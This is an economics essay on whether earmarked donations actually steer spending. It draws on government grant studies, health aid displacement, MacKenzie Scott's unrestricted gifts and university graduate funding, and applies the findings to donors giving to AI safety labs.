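In an earlier review also titled *The Flypaper Effect*, Hines and Thaler (1995) wrote that, in theory, a grant should raise spending in most US states by 5 to 10 percent of the grant's value. Many studies had found much larger effects, some near 100 percent. They also described similar behavior in firms. Hines and Thaler write that when Congress decided to share a federal surplus among the states in the 1830s, long before economists tested the effect, it expected the states to spend the money on public works.

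Governments that like to spend may also attract more grants. Inman describes four studies that avoid much of this problem by using changes in funding that the recipients didn't choose.

| Source of the money | Extra spending per extra dollar | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal aid to school districts, recalculated after each census | $1.00 in the first year | No, it was gone after three years |
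| Windfall tax revenue for US states after the 1986 federal tax reform | $0.40 | Yes |
| States' settlement with the tobacco industry | $0.20, on tobacco control alone | Yes |
| Swedish aid to municipalities that had lost more than 2 percent of their population through out-migration | $1.00 | Yes |

The tobacco result is the closest to an earmark. States spent 20 cents of each settlement dollar on tobacco control, while extra personal income raised that spending by almost nothing. The source of the money seems to have had some influence on how states spent it.

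Economists disagree about why money sticks. Hines and Thaler suggest that voters use mental accounts, treating public money as the government's responsibility and private income as their own. A nonprofit manager might similarly think of a gift as "interpretability money." Inman prefers a political explanation, in which voters can't write a contract that makes officials spend exactly as voters want, so officials keep more of the grant than voters would choose.

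The flypaper effect is only indirect evidence on whether earmarks steer spending, because most studies of it compare a grant to a government with extra income for its citizens. Their results suggest that money tends to stay in the public sector once it gets there, but a government could keep every dollar of a roads grant and still move its own roads money to schools. A donor to an AI safety lab already knows that the money will stay in the lab. Measuring the steering effect requires comparing an earmarked dollar with an unrestricted dollar to the same recipient, and state lotteries make that comparison possible.

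### Lottery money for schools

Many US states run lotteries, and some promise the profits to schools. These earmarks ought to be easy to offset, because states generally spend far more on education than their lotteries bring in.

Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed spending over time in states with lotteries. Of the 38 lottery states, 16 earmarked their profits for primary and secondary education. They estimated that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached schools. They could reject a dollar-for-dollar increase in spending, but found it very likely that an earmarked dollar raised school spending more than an unearmarked one.

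*Does Earmarking Matter?*, another study of state lotteries, found that a lottery dollar earmarked for education raised current education spending by about 36 cents more than one without an earmark. This is a steering effect of +0.36, although conventional theory predicts zero because the earmark didn't constrain the legislature.

The two results fit together surprisingly well. Suppose a state would put 20 cents of any new unrestricted dollar into schools. In the earlier model, a steering effect of 0.36 then implies a *k* of 0.55, so the legislature undoes a bit more than half of the earmark. Pass-through would be 56 cents per earmarked dollar, which is within Evans and Zhang's range. The 20 cents is an assumption, and states that earmark lottery money may differ from those that don't. Still, these estimates are hard to reconcile with either full offset or none.

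Legislators have reasons both to add to earmarked money and to offset it with cuts. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker suggest in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures* that an earmark might raise the political reward for spending on schools, so that legislators add tax money. But a well-publicized education lottery might also convince voters that schools have enough, and legislators could then safely spend tax money elsewhere. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* reports that some scholars think legislators divert enough to leave education with less money over the long run.

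An earmark can also change how a government divides money within the sector it names. In *Supplement or Supplant?*, Bell, Wehde and Stucky studied lottery money earmarked for higher education. Overall appropriations rose slightly and merit-based financial aid rose a lot, but need-based aid fell. Poor students may therefore have been worse off than they would have been without the earmark.

### Roads and clinics in Vietnam

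Development aid offers a finer test, because donors often pay for a specific project in a specific place. Between 1997 and 2001, a World Bank project in 18 Vietnamese provinces aimed to rehabilitate 5,000 kilometers of rural roads, and its terms ruled out building new ones. Local governments could have taken the money and moved their own road budgets to other places or uses.

To find out what they did, researchers surveyed 200 communes, the local units within districts, in six provinces (Mu and van de Walle 2008, *Rural Roads and Local Market Development in Vietnam*). The researchers drew half of the communes at random from lists of places with proposed projects, and half from other communes in districts that also had proposed projects. The first survey began in June 1997, before the work started, and more rounds followed in 1999, 2001 and 2003.

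The result depends on how carefully one compares the two groups. In *Do Donors Get What They Paid For?* (2005), a simple comparison of changes in project and non-project communes put the project's net contribution to rehabilitated roads close to zero. That would suggest complete offset if both groups would have changed in the same way without the project, but they might not have, because officials hadn't assigned projects at random.

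van de Walle and Mu (2007), in *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*, matched project communes with similar communes outside the project before comparing them. Project communes gained significantly more improved road, counting both rehabilitation and new construction. The rise in rehabilitated road was smaller than the project intended, because some of the money had gone into new roads despite the rules. Van de Walle and Mu found no evidence that local governments had moved resources to other communes or to other basic infrastructure. The aid stayed in the road sector, but the communes used part of it to build the kind of road that they wanted.

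According to the World Bank post, Adam Wagstaff's study of a health project in selected Vietnamese provinces found no sign that health money had leaked into other sectors. It did find a lot of offsetting between provinces within the health sector. The health ministry had said at the start that it would move its own funding to compensate the provinces the project left out.

Wagstaff (2008), in *Fungibility and the Impact of Development Assistance*, warns that the usual comparison of target and non-target areas may misestimate a project's benefits when this kind of offset occurs. If the ministry sends the freed money to the non-target provinces, they improve because of the project too, so the comparison can make the project look useless even if it helped the whole country.

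In both Vietnamese cases, money moved from the target to close substitutes. An earmark for "AI safety research" at a university might work quite well, while an earmark for one interpretability method at a lab with three interpretability teams could easily fail, because the lab can shift work among them without much trouble.

### Health aid to governments

The most prominent evidence for offset comes from health. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, examined 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They calculated each government's own contribution for each year by subtracting the health aid it received from its total health spending. They then estimated how that contribution changed with aid, controlling for factors such as national income, the size of government and HIV prevalence.

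Each dollar of aid to a government was associated with a fall of 43 to 46 cents in its own health spending. Allowing for gradual adjustment raised the estimate to between $1.01 and $1.14, more than the aid itself. At 43 cents, donors would need to give about $1.75 to raise health spending by $1. Lu and colleagues attribute this to finance ministries, which cut health budgets when aid arrives. They note that health ministries are seldom strong enough to resist, so a program head with little power can't do much to protect a budget.

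By contrast, each dollar of aid to nongovernmental organizations was associated with governments spending 58 cents to $1.72 more of their own money. Lu and colleagues couldn't explain why.

The data were poor. More than a third of the WHO spending figures were missing, and Lu and colleagues filled them in statistically. Where WHO and the International Monetary Fund both had figures, the two sets correlated at only 0.65. Researchers could trace $5.7 billion of the $19 billion in health aid for 2006 to the recipient countries in the study.

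David Roodman, an economist who had written software for the statistical method that Lu and colleagues used, raised a different objection, first set out in the Center for Global Development's *Squishy Findings on Aid Fungibility* (2010). Aid may cause governments to spend less on health, but governments that spend little on health may also attract more aid. The method tries to separate the two effects by using past aid as a stand-in for current aid, assuming that past aid affects today's health spending only through today's aid. Users can build a great many of these stand-ins, and having too many weakens the test meant to detect bad ones.

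Roodman obtained the data and code in 2012 and reduced the number of stand-ins. The test then began to fail, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). Roodman concluded that the correlation might be real but that Lu and colleagues hadn't shown what caused it. He also pointed out that if health aid were completely displaced, the large US program for treating HIV abroad would have put no additional people on treatment, which is hard to believe.

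Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid also challenged the study, arguing in an essay that outliers and questionable data had driven the result. They withdrew the essay in *Retraction* (2012) after finding that they had reported the wrong regression, and said that the corrected analysis gave an effect of similar size to the original.

A more technical objection concerns aid that never passes through the government's accounts. Suppose a donor builds a $10 million hospital itself, while the government spends $50 million of its own money on health, as planned. A researcher who assumes that the $50 million in the government's accounts includes the donor's $10 million will conclude that the government spent only $40 million of its own. The government will wrongly appear to have cut its health spending by the full value of the hospital.

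Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated the two kinds of aid for education and health. Technical assistance, which mostly bypasses government budgets, caused little or no displacement. CSAE's *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, a blog post from an Oxford research center, describes a reanalysis of the data that Lu and colleagues used. Under plausible assumptions about how much aid was off-budget, displacement was often modest or zero, even in the long run.

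In *The fungibility of health aid*, Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013) replied that the original data captured aid given through government budgets well enough. They added 23 countries and four years, used two methods that address the measurement problem, and still found significant displacement. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), including two of the original researchers, also defended displacement as the average pattern. They conceded that they had no meaningful knowledge of where the displaced money goes.

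The effect looks smaller in newer data, at least at first sight. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through the public sector rose by 1 percent relative to national income, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026 percent the following year, which they call modest. The drop disappeared when they measured money per person instead of as a share of the economy.

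But a small percentage of a government's health budget can equal a large share of the aid it receives. On average in their data, governments spent 2.2 percent of national income on health from their own funds, while aid through the public sector came to 0.36 percent. At those averages, the estimate implies that governments withdrew very roughly 16 cents per extra dollar of aid in the following year. In the model, each year's spending also depends heavily on the previous year's. If that effect accumulates fully, the loss grows to around 50 cents.

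Aid to governments correlates with lower domestic health spending in several datasets, though nobody has settled how large the causal effect is. But Federspiel and Borghi found no displacement of government spending when aid went through private or civil society organizations, and Lu and colleagues had found none either. This fits GiveWell's point that an earmark works better when the people who receive it don't share a budget with the people who could offset it.

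### Why the estimates differ

Matching rules on some grants make the flypaper effect look stronger than it is. Suppose a donor matches a lab's own spending on interpretability dollar for dollar. If the lab cuts that spending by $100,000, it also loses $100,000 from the donor, so it has less reason to offset the grant. A researcher who mistakes the matching grant for a fixed one will see little displacement and attribute this to the flypaper effect. Inman notes, however, that the effect remains even when researchers classify grants correctly.

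Displacement also depends on what the recipient was already funding. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, found that some countries cut their own health spending as aid rose, while others kept it steady or increased it. They suggest that governments may displace aid more readily when it pays for activities they already supported, and less readily when it extends a program. They cite research suggesting that governments in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand raised their own HIV spending as HIV aid grew. This is the same principle as GiveWell's first condition, since a government can't withdraw money it wasn't spending.

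The effect of an earmark can fade over time. Federal money for US school districts stayed entirely in school budgets in the first year, but after three years the districts had returned most of it to voters as lower taxes. The health estimates also grow when researchers allow for slow adjustment. The effects of the Swedish grants and the tobacco settlement did not fade, but a donor who checks the budget a year after giving may be checking too early.

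Earmarked gifts may also affect a program's budget after they end. Dieleman and Hanlon (2013), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, looked separately at increases and decreases in aid to 119 countries. Governments cut their own health spending by 62 cents for each additional dollar of aid, but made no detectable change when aid fell. If a lab behaved like this, a $1 million gift for interpretability might lead it to move $620,000 of its own money out of that program and not move it back after the gift ran out, leaving the program smaller than it was before the gift. However, the estimate for falling aid is very imprecise and is compatible with governments replacing every lost dollar.

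The hardest problem is probably that grants follow existing preferences. Inman describes Brian Knight's study of US highway grants, in which a simple estimate suggested that states spent the entire grant on highways. But legislators from states that valued highways most had bargained hardest for the money. When Knight corrected for this, the data no longer supported the full effect, although a partial one remained possible. In health, Roodman worried about the opposite bias, that aid goes to governments that spend little. The donor's choice of recipients can therefore make money look stickier or more fungible than it is.

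AI safety donations raise the same problem as highway grants. Someone who wants more interpretability research will naturally give to a lab that is excited about interpretability. Even if the lab's spending on it then rises by the full amount of the gift, the earmark may have had no effect, because the lab might have spent an unrestricted gift the same way.

Finally, donors and recipients sometimes agree on a plan for a whole sector. In *The impact of SWAps on health aid displacement of domestic health expenditure*, Sweeney, Suhrcke and Jeon (2018) found that these "sector-wide approaches" may reduce displacement, possibly because the two sides have to discuss the entire health budget and not just the donor's part of it. Economists had expected the opposite, because these approaches put fewer constraints on how a government uses health aid.

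### How far a government resembles a small nonprofit

Many of the frictions that make it hard for governments to move money are weaker in an AI safety organization with 30 employees. It has no voters, and no legislature has to approve a transfer. The executive director can probably see the whole budget in one spreadsheet and may have hired every program head personally.

Size seems to matter even among governments. Inman describes research finding that New York school districts with more than 20,000 students spent every dollar of state aid they received. In smaller districts, aid had about the same effect on spending as the equivalent personal income, as simple theory predicts. Inman thinks voters find it harder to control large governments. If the same is true of boards and directors, a small nonprofit should offset earmarks more readily than a ministry does.

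On the other hand, small organizations have fewer ways to offset a gift. Suppose that four of the 30 employees work on interpretability, two paid from flexible money and two from earlier grants. A donor then pays for three more. The lab can free up at most the two salaries it pays from flexible money. To do that and still hire the three people it promised, it would have to move or dismiss two researchers it presumably wants to keep. The team would therefore grow from four people to at least five. A government that receives lottery money for schools can offset the whole gift, because its school budget is many times larger.

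Small nonprofits also know their donors. Legislators never meet most of the people who buy lottery tickets, but a lab's director may have lunch with a donor who gives $500,000, and will hope to get the same amount from them next year. That donor can ask how many people worked on interpretability before the gift and how many do now, and the answer is hard to disguise at a lab with seven interpretability researchers.

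Some of these differences would raise the figure for a lab and others would lower it, so the 50 to 70 cents from the lottery studies can't be treated as a known rate for labs. But the public-budget evidence suggests that a *k* of exactly 1 is a poor default. If large legislatures that are legally free to offset an earmark leave a good part of it in place, some nonprofit directors probably do too. A gift to a small lab is most likely to increase spending on the donor's chosen purpose when it pays for people the lab wouldn't otherwise have hired, and least likely when it covers salaries the lab was already paying from its flexible pool.

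## The case for choosing an organization and giving without restrictions

A donor could also let the people who run the organization decide how to spend the money. On this view, the decision that matters is which organization to support, and restricting the gift does little good and some harm. Foundations increasingly give this way. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, reports that unrestricted gifts rose from 30 percent of foundation grants to US nonprofits in 2016 to 42 percent in 2022.

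In the same 2009 post where it argued that charities can offset restricted gifts, GiveWell offered donors a rule of thumb, which was to find an organization whose existing priorities they are comfortable with and give unrestricted. A restriction that the charity offsets still means record-keeping for the staff, and one that it can't offset gives the program more money than its managers wanted. GiveWell compared restricting a gift to "micromanaging" and worried that the charity might spend the extra money badly or use a technicality to get around the donor's intentions.

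The argument for unrestricted giving is strongest where managers know things the donor can't. Suppose a donor gives a lab $1 million in March, earmarked for interpretability. By June, the two interpretability researchers the lab wanted have taken other jobs, and an excellent agent foundations researcher has applied. The lab could hire that researcher if the money were unrestricted. Because of the earmark, it has to hire its third choice in interpretability, hold the money or ask the donor to lift the restriction.

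But the donor and the lab may disagree about whether agent foundations is worth funding, and knowing who is available to hire doesn't settle that. The answer from Ian Turner, the commenter with a background in arts nonprofits, was that donors who trust a charity to spend their money well should trust it to divide the money well, and those who don't should probably look for another charity.

That makes trust all or nothing, but a donor might reasonably think that a lab has the field's best interpretability team and poor judgment about what else to work on. Giving to another organization would then mean funding a weaker interpretability team. Suppose the lab would put half of an unrestricted gift into interpretability, while a specialist organization would put all of it there. If the donor sees no value in the lab's other work, the lab is the better choice only if its interpretability team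 does more than twice as much good per dollar as the specialist's. If the donor thinks the lab's other work is half as valuable as its interpretability work, the lab is the better choice if its team does over a third more good per dollar than the specialist's.

The rule also requires donors to find out an organization's real priorities. GiveWell admitted that this can be very difficult, since charities tend to assure donors that their money will fund whichever program the donors like most.

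### MacKenzie Scott's reasons

The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given this way on a very large scale. By June 2026 she had donated more than $26 billion in over 2,700 gifts, according to Fortune (2026), with no applications or progress reports. (The first recipients did have a small obligation. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Giving Big* mentions an annual three-page letter for three years.)

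Scott has given several reasons for not restricting her gifts. When she announced her first large round in July 2020, she wrote that she had left the gifts unrestricted to give the recipients "maximum flexibility" (quoted in The NonProfit Times). In another post that year, she complained that nonprofits are "chronically diverted from their work by fundraising" and by donors' reporting requirements (quoted in Walsh). A year later, she wrote that solutions are "best designed and implemented by others," according to Worth. The name of her giving organization, Yield Giving, refers to the same idea, which its *Sharing Project* describes as "adding value by giving up control."

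Scott still chooses who gets the money. Her team quietly researches nonprofits, looking for stable finances, a track record of several years, evidence of results and experienced leaders. Only 44 percent of early recipients had an interview with the team. Her approach therefore puts most of the donor's work before the gift, as does GiveWell's rule of thumb.

### The nonprofit starvation cycle

Scott's complaint about reporting resembles an older argument about overhead, the costs that don't belong to any one program, such as accounting, computer systems and fundraising. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes a loop that begins with funders who expect unrealistically low overhead. Nonprofits feel pressure to meet those expectations, so they spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. Funders see the low figures and keep expecting them.

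Gregory and Howard, consultants at Bridgespan, found that one nonprofit client spent about 31 percent of the value of a government grant on administering it, but the funder allowed only 13 percent for indirect costs. On a $100,000 grant, the client would have to find the other $18,000 elsewhere, presumably from its flexible money. A restricted grant can therefore use up some of an organization's flexible money even if nobody is trying to offset the grant.

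They also studied four youth charities that reported overhead of 13 to 22 percent of their spending, when the real figures were 17 to 35 percent. Smile Train, the cleft charity in GiveWell's example, had told donors that none of their money would go to overhead. It had overhead but assigned those costs to gifts from its "founding supporters."

A donor can accept the starvation cycle as an argument against underpaying for overhead and still earmark donations. Someone who funds only interpretability can still pay a fair share of the lab's rent and accounting. Gregory and Howard recommend that restricted grants cover their share of such costs, although they also want funders to give more general support.

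### What 567 nonprofits did with Scott's money

If restrictions had been holding nonprofits back, a large unrestricted gift should have changed how they spent their money. Walsh tested this with Scott's gifts, which were large, unrestricted and mostly unexpected. The sample is 567 nonprofits that each received one gift between 2020 and 2022. It excludes churches, hospitals, universities and organizations that got less than a fifth of their revenue from donations. The average gift was $8.4 million and equaled, on average, 97 percent of the recipient's 2019 revenue.

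Walsh matched each recipient with four nonprofits that had similar expenses, donations, grantmaking and staff numbers in the four years before the gift. The study then compared how much the two groups changed, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If a recipient's annual spending rose by $5 million while spending at its matches rose by $1 million, the estimated effect of the gift is $4 million.

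This method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel if Scott had given nothing. They had done so since 2012, which supports the assumption. But Scott's team was looking for promising organizations, and if it picked ones that were already about to grow, some of the growth would have happened without the gifts.

In the year of the gift and the two years after it, recipients collected additional donations and government grants worth 64 percent of the average gift. Their extra spending over those three years equaled 106 percent of the average gift. For each dollar of the average gift, they spent about 26 cents more on grants to individuals and other organizations, 32 cents more on pay and 47 cents more on everything else.

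The extra donations may have come more from Scott's attention than from the lack of restrictions. Hungerman, Harrison and Li (2026), in *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?*, studied a foundation that gave publicity, networking and advice to some of the losers of a $100 million funding competition. The smaller charities among them raised substantially more afterwards, though the foundation had given them no money. Yonce (2023), in *Unrestricted Cash Windfalls and Nonprofit Operating Outcomes*, found that donations tended to be lower after unrestricted windfalls in general, the opposite of Walsh's result.

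The rise in grants is more surprising, because it includes organizations that had made hardly any before. Nonprofits in the sample that mainly ran their own programs had been spending about 2 percent of their money on grants. Two years after Scott's gift, that share had risen by 2.5 percentage points. One food bank, for example, passed money to churches, school districts and other food banks.

Walsh's explanation is that these organizations had diminishing returns in their own programs, so at some point another dollar did more good elsewhere. This assumes that managers were trying to do as much good as possible with the money. If the explanation is right, they behaved as GiveWell thought Smile Train would when it ran short of surgeons. A donor who picked an organization for its own expertise might still be disappointed that a quarter of the new spending went out as grants.

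Apart from the grants, recipients divided the new spending in roughly the same proportions as before. This somewhat supports the earlier model's assumption that shares stay constant.

But the support is indirect, because Walsh worked from tax forms and measured the share of spending that went to each type of cost. Suppose one lab puts an entire gift into interpretability and another splits a similar gift between interpretability and agent foundations. Both could spend 70 percent on salaries and 15 percent on overhead, and their tax forms would look the same.

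Walsh's study also can't show whether an earmark for one research program would have moved more money into that program, because the study compares an unrestricted gift with no gift.

### Whether overhead was starved

The study tests the starvation cycle more directly. If donors' limits had kept overhead below what managers wanted, managers with millions of dollars of unrestricted money should have raised overhead's share of spending. On average, the share rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point, which Walsh could not distinguish from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 1.9 points, so a large average increase is unlikely.

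Overhead also did not rise more at nonprofits that had relied heavily on government grants and restricted foundation grants, where the limits should have been tightest. Walsh found no clear change in savings relative to spending either, though the estimate for cash and other liquid savings is much less precise.

The limits on overhead therefore seem not to have constrained the average recipient. Its overhead probably grew in dollars, but only in proportion to its other spending. Yonce's results suggest the same, since organizations that received windfalls tended to focus more on program spending and to pay down debt.

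There are several reasons not to take this as the end of the starvation cycle:

- **The data.** The overhead figures come from the tax forms on which, according to Gregory and Howard, nonprofits routinely understate overhead. A recipient that bought a new accounting system and booked it under programs would show no increase.
- **Other donors.** Scott's gift removed the limits on her own money, but other donors could still judge the recipient by its overhead ratio. An organization trying to raise more money from them had a reason to keep the ratio low.
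- **The sample.** Scott's team chose nonprofits with stable finances, and they spent an average of $22.3 million a year, compared with $3.6 million for all charities that file the same form. A small charity with broken computers was less likely to be among them.
- **The average.** As Walsh notes, some recipients may have raised their overhead share while others cut it.

An AI safety organization with 30 employees is closer in size to the charities Gregory and Howard worried about than to the average Scott recipient. But Walsh's finding still counts against the claim that overhead restrictions cripple nonprofits in general.

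### Higher pay

Restrictions might also protect donors from managers who would spend flexible money on themselves. Two years after the gift, the highest-paid employee at the average recipient earned $20,900 (9 percent) more than expected from the comparison group. Average pay rose by $13,100 (13.6 percent) for the next four highest-paid people and by $2,700 (5.8 percent) for everyone below them.

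The raises for the five top earners together cost about 1.7 cents a year per dollar of the average gift. Pay rarely falls after it rises, so Walsh also calculated the cost if the raises were permanent and the extra donations were temporary. At an interest rate of 4.5 percent, the present value of the raises would be 23 cents per dollar of the gift and the extra donations combined. This is a projection, because most of that money would be paid after the period in the data.

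Walsh is cautious about interpreting the raises. Managers may have used their new freedom to benefit themselves, which is a traditional argument for restricting gifts. But pay had been fairly modest, averaging $232,000 for the highest-paid employee and $96,000 for the next four, and the study didn't examine whether raises improved productivity or kept good people from leaving. The raises might also have rewarded past work, although Walsh notes that such rewards are usually one-time bonuses and these raises were almost entirely in base pay. Yonce found that executive pay rose only after a delay and suggested that boards were rewarding executives for managing more charitable work.

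### What the recipients think

Scott's recipients are much more enthusiastic than Walsh's results suggest. In *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed them for the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that studies donors. Leaders of 813 organizations responded, 43 percent of those invited. Seventy percent said the gift had significantly strengthened, or would strengthen, their ability to achieve their mission, and nearly 90 percent reported no negative consequences.

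The recipients had good reason to be happy. In CEP's first survey, nearly 90 percent of respondents said Scott's gift was the largest unrestricted donation they had ever received, according to Fortune (2022). They were comparing a gift of several million dollars with no gift, so their answers don't distinguish the value of the freedom from the value of the money. CEP had also received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the research with other donors' money.

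CEP also surveyed 243 foundation leaders, who were less sure. About a third thought Scott's approach was quite or very effective at increasing the impact of the nonprofits she funded, and 36 percent said they didn't know. Their most common worry was a funding cliff, in which an organization expands and then can't pay for the expansion once the gift runs out. Only 7 percent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty with this.

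The surveys seem to conflict with Walsh on how quickly recipients spent the money. In mid-2024, the typical 2021 recipient told CEP it had spent 40 percent of its gift, and the typical 2022 recipient 30 percent. Walsh found extra spending equal to 106 percent of the average gift within two years.

Both can be right, because the leaders described what they had charged to Scott's gift, while Walsh measured the change in total spending. Extra donations worth 64 percent of the gift could have paid for much of the growth in spending. The remaining 42 percent would have had to come from the gift itself or from other savings, which is close to what the leaders reported.

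The findings on savings are harder to reconcile. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that two years after the gift, the typical recipient had enough reserves to cover twice as many months of expenses as comparable nonprofits, while Walsh found no clear change in savings relative to spending. CEP counted only unrestricted reserves, which an unrestricted gift increases until the organization spends it, whereas Walsh counted cash and investments whether or not a donor had restricted them. CEP also didn't adjust for any difference in reserves before the gift. Still, 56 percent of leaders said they had used or would use part of the money to build reserves, so at least some probably wanted more savings than they had.

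CEP's survey also covered programs, which Walsh couldn't see in tax forms. Sixty-one percent of leaders had put or planned to put some of the gift into new programs, and 39 percent into expanding existing work to new places. About half said the gift had let them take risks they wouldn't otherwise have considered. CEP didn't report how much money went to each use, but these answers make it look less likely that each program's share of the budget stays constant. A lab that spends 30 percent of its budget on interpretability might use all of an unrestricted $1 million gift to start a different program.

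More than a third of the organizations that received Scott's money now ask other funders for more unrestricted grants, but only 4 percent had turned down a grant because it was restricted. Recipients may have decided that restricted money is still well worth taking. They may also have found restrictions easier to live with, since an organization with several million dollars of new flexible money can more easily offset the next donor's earmark.

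## Do charities and universities offset restricted money?

An organization with plenty of flexible money can offset an earmark, but it might not. Governments seem to undo part of what donors and voters ask for, but charities and universities have no finance ministry or voters, so they may behave differently. Few researchers have tested whether they offset restricted money. The closest test is about graduate students at American universities in the 1980s.

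### Who pays for graduate students

Around 1990, many people expected the United States to run short of PhDs, and some proposed that the federal government support more graduate students. Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer (1993), in *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?*, asked whether universities would react by supporting fewer students themselves.

Ehrenberg and colleagues used a National Science Foundation survey of 200 universities that grant doctorates. The survey counted full-time science and engineering graduate students in fall 1983 and fall 1984, separating those supported mainly by the university's own funds from those supported mainly by outside sources, mostly federal agencies. The researchers looked at how each university changed from one year to the next, allowing for changes in its scientific staff and in the number of science degrees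 it awarded. Comparing universities with each other would have hidden any offset, because universities that prioritize research tend to win many grants and also spend a lot of their own money.

When outside funders supported 100 more students, universities supported 22 to 23 fewer. They seemed to adjust fully within a year. About half of the universities had lost outside support that year, so the estimate also applies when outside funders drop 100 students and the university picks up 22 or 23 of them.

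If every student costs the same, pass-through is 0.77 or 0.78. The steering effect must be lower, because a university would have spent some of an unrestricted gift on graduate students too. Ehrenberg and colleagues did not estimate how much. If it were 10 cents per dollar, the steering effect would be about +0.67 and *k*, the willingness to offset, would be about 0.25. A similar calculation for state lotteries gave a *k* of 0.55, so on these assumptions the universities offset less of the outside money than the states did.

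The average covers some very different responses. Only the large research universities offset at all, meaning those that awarded at least 50 doctorates a year and received at least $33.5 million a year in federal research support. At these, 100 more outside-funded students displaced about 40 university-funded students if the university was public and 25 to 29 if it was private, a gap that could easily be chance. The smaller universities showed no clear response. Fields differed as well:

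| Field | Change in university-funded students per 100 more outside-funded students | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | −48 | 0.52 |
| Psychology | −41 | 0.59 |
| Life sciences | −38 | 0.62 |
| Social sciences | −22 | 0.78 |
| Engineering | −20 | 0.80 |
| Mathematical sciences | −10 (may be zero) | 0.90 |
| Environmental sciences | +25 | 1.25 |

There was weak evidence that fields offset more when the university had been paying for more of their students, as GiveWell's first condition predicts.

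Some of the freed money probably went to other sciences. When outside funders supported 100 more students elsewhere in a university, the university paid for about 4 more in the mathematical sciences. The estimates for the social sciences and psychology were also positive, but too imprecise to rely on. The survey didn't cover the humanities, so its data can't show whether any of the freed money went there.

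### Narrow targets leak more

Universities support graduate students in several ways. A research assistant works on a professor's project, a teaching assistant helps teach undergraduates, and a fellow gets money without having to do either. An outside funder usually chooses one of these kinds of support, and a university that wants a different mix can adjust the others.

Ehrenberg and colleagues found that when a university had 100 more research assistants on outside funding, it supported about 20 fewer with its own money. But it also supported about 9 more fellows, 11 more teaching assistants, and 8 fewer students on other support such as tuition waivers. The estimates for teaching assistants and other support are of borderline statistical significance. In total, the university supported only 9 fewer students. A funder who wanted more research assistants therefore lost a fifth of the effect,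 while one who wanted more graduate students of any kind lost less than a tenth.

The mathematical sciences were a more extreme case. For every 100 additional outside fellowships, there were 55 fewer university fellowships, though the total number of university-funded students didn't fall. Universities instead supported these students through tuition waivers and, probably, teaching assistantships. The money stayed in the field, but the cuts to university fellowships offset more than half of the added outside ones.

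When outsiders paid for 100 more teaching assistantships, universities paid for about 80 fewer and didn't visibly spend the savings on other graduate students. A university needs a certain number of people to teach its undergraduates, so it may have little use for extras. This estimate rests on very few cases, since less than 2 percent of outside-funded students had teaching assistantships.

The same thing could happen in an AI safety lab. A donor might pay for a postdoctoral fellow in interpretability, and the lab might respond by turning one of its own fellowships into an engineering job on the same team. This would largely satisfy a donor who wanted more interpretability work, but not one who thought the field needed more fellowships, because the number of fellowships would stay the same.

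### Students are not dollars

The study counted people because the survey recorded people, not dollars. In a comment published with the chapter, the economist Michael McPherson showed how this can hide an offset. Suppose a university was going to give a student a $15,000 fellowship, and a federal fellowship pays for it instead. The university spends $5,000 of the savings on a student who would otherwise have gotten nothing, and $10,000 on something unrelated. It still supports the same number of students with its own money, so the data show no offset, even though two-thirds of the money has left student aid. McPherson thought the shifts between research and teaching assistantships fit this explanation.

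Headcounts can also overstate how much support universities withdraw. If a student with a $15,000 university tuition waiver also wins a $16,000 federal stipend, the survey now counts that student as federally supported. The university appears to have withdrawn its support even though it still provides the full waiver.

One year is also a short time to observe how a university responds. McPherson expected the offset to shrink over time, because a dean with a lasting new source of federal money would first use it for students the university already had and expand the program later. For health aid to governments, the estimated offset instead grew when researchers allowed for slow adjustment. A university that is expanding its chemistry department will probably win more grants and also pay for more students itself. That would make the offset look smaller than it is, and comparing each university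 with itself a year earlier doesn't remove the problem.

### When outside money attracts a university's own

Studies of research spending point toward even less offset. Connolly (1997), in *Does external funding of academic research crowd out institutional support?*, followed universities' internal and external research money over time and found that more of either led to more of the other. Connolly's explanation is that funding signals quality. A university that sees a department win outside grants may conclude that the department is good and add its own money, which helps the department win the next grant.

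Outside grants can also be expensive for the institutions that receive them. Ehrenberg, Rizzo and Jakubson (2003) found that universities were paying a growing share of research costs themselves even as outside support grew. Some of that money went to equipment and staff for newly hired scientists. Universities whose own research spending grew fastest also had the largest increases in students per faculty member, and the private ones raised tuition more, so undergraduates were paying for some of the research.

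In the model, this would be a negative *k*, which came up earlier only as one commenter's hypothetical. It could also happen at a lab. If a $1 million gift pays for three interpretability researchers, they may need computing time, an engineer and a manager that the gift doesn't cover, and the lab would have to take money from agent foundations to pay for them. But ambition leads universities both to seek grants and to spend their own money, so part of this pattern would exist even if grants had no influence on budgets.

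From 1991, the Mellon Foundation gave over $80 million to 51 departments at 10 research universities to help doctoral students finish their degrees. *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education* (Groen, Jakubson and colleagues, 2006) compared these departments with control departments. Students in the funded departments dropped out a little less and finished a little sooner, partly because they had better financial support, so the universities probably didn't offset the whole grant. But the departments had also admitted fewer students, which leaves more money for each student even if the budget stays the same, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the grant added to spending on students.

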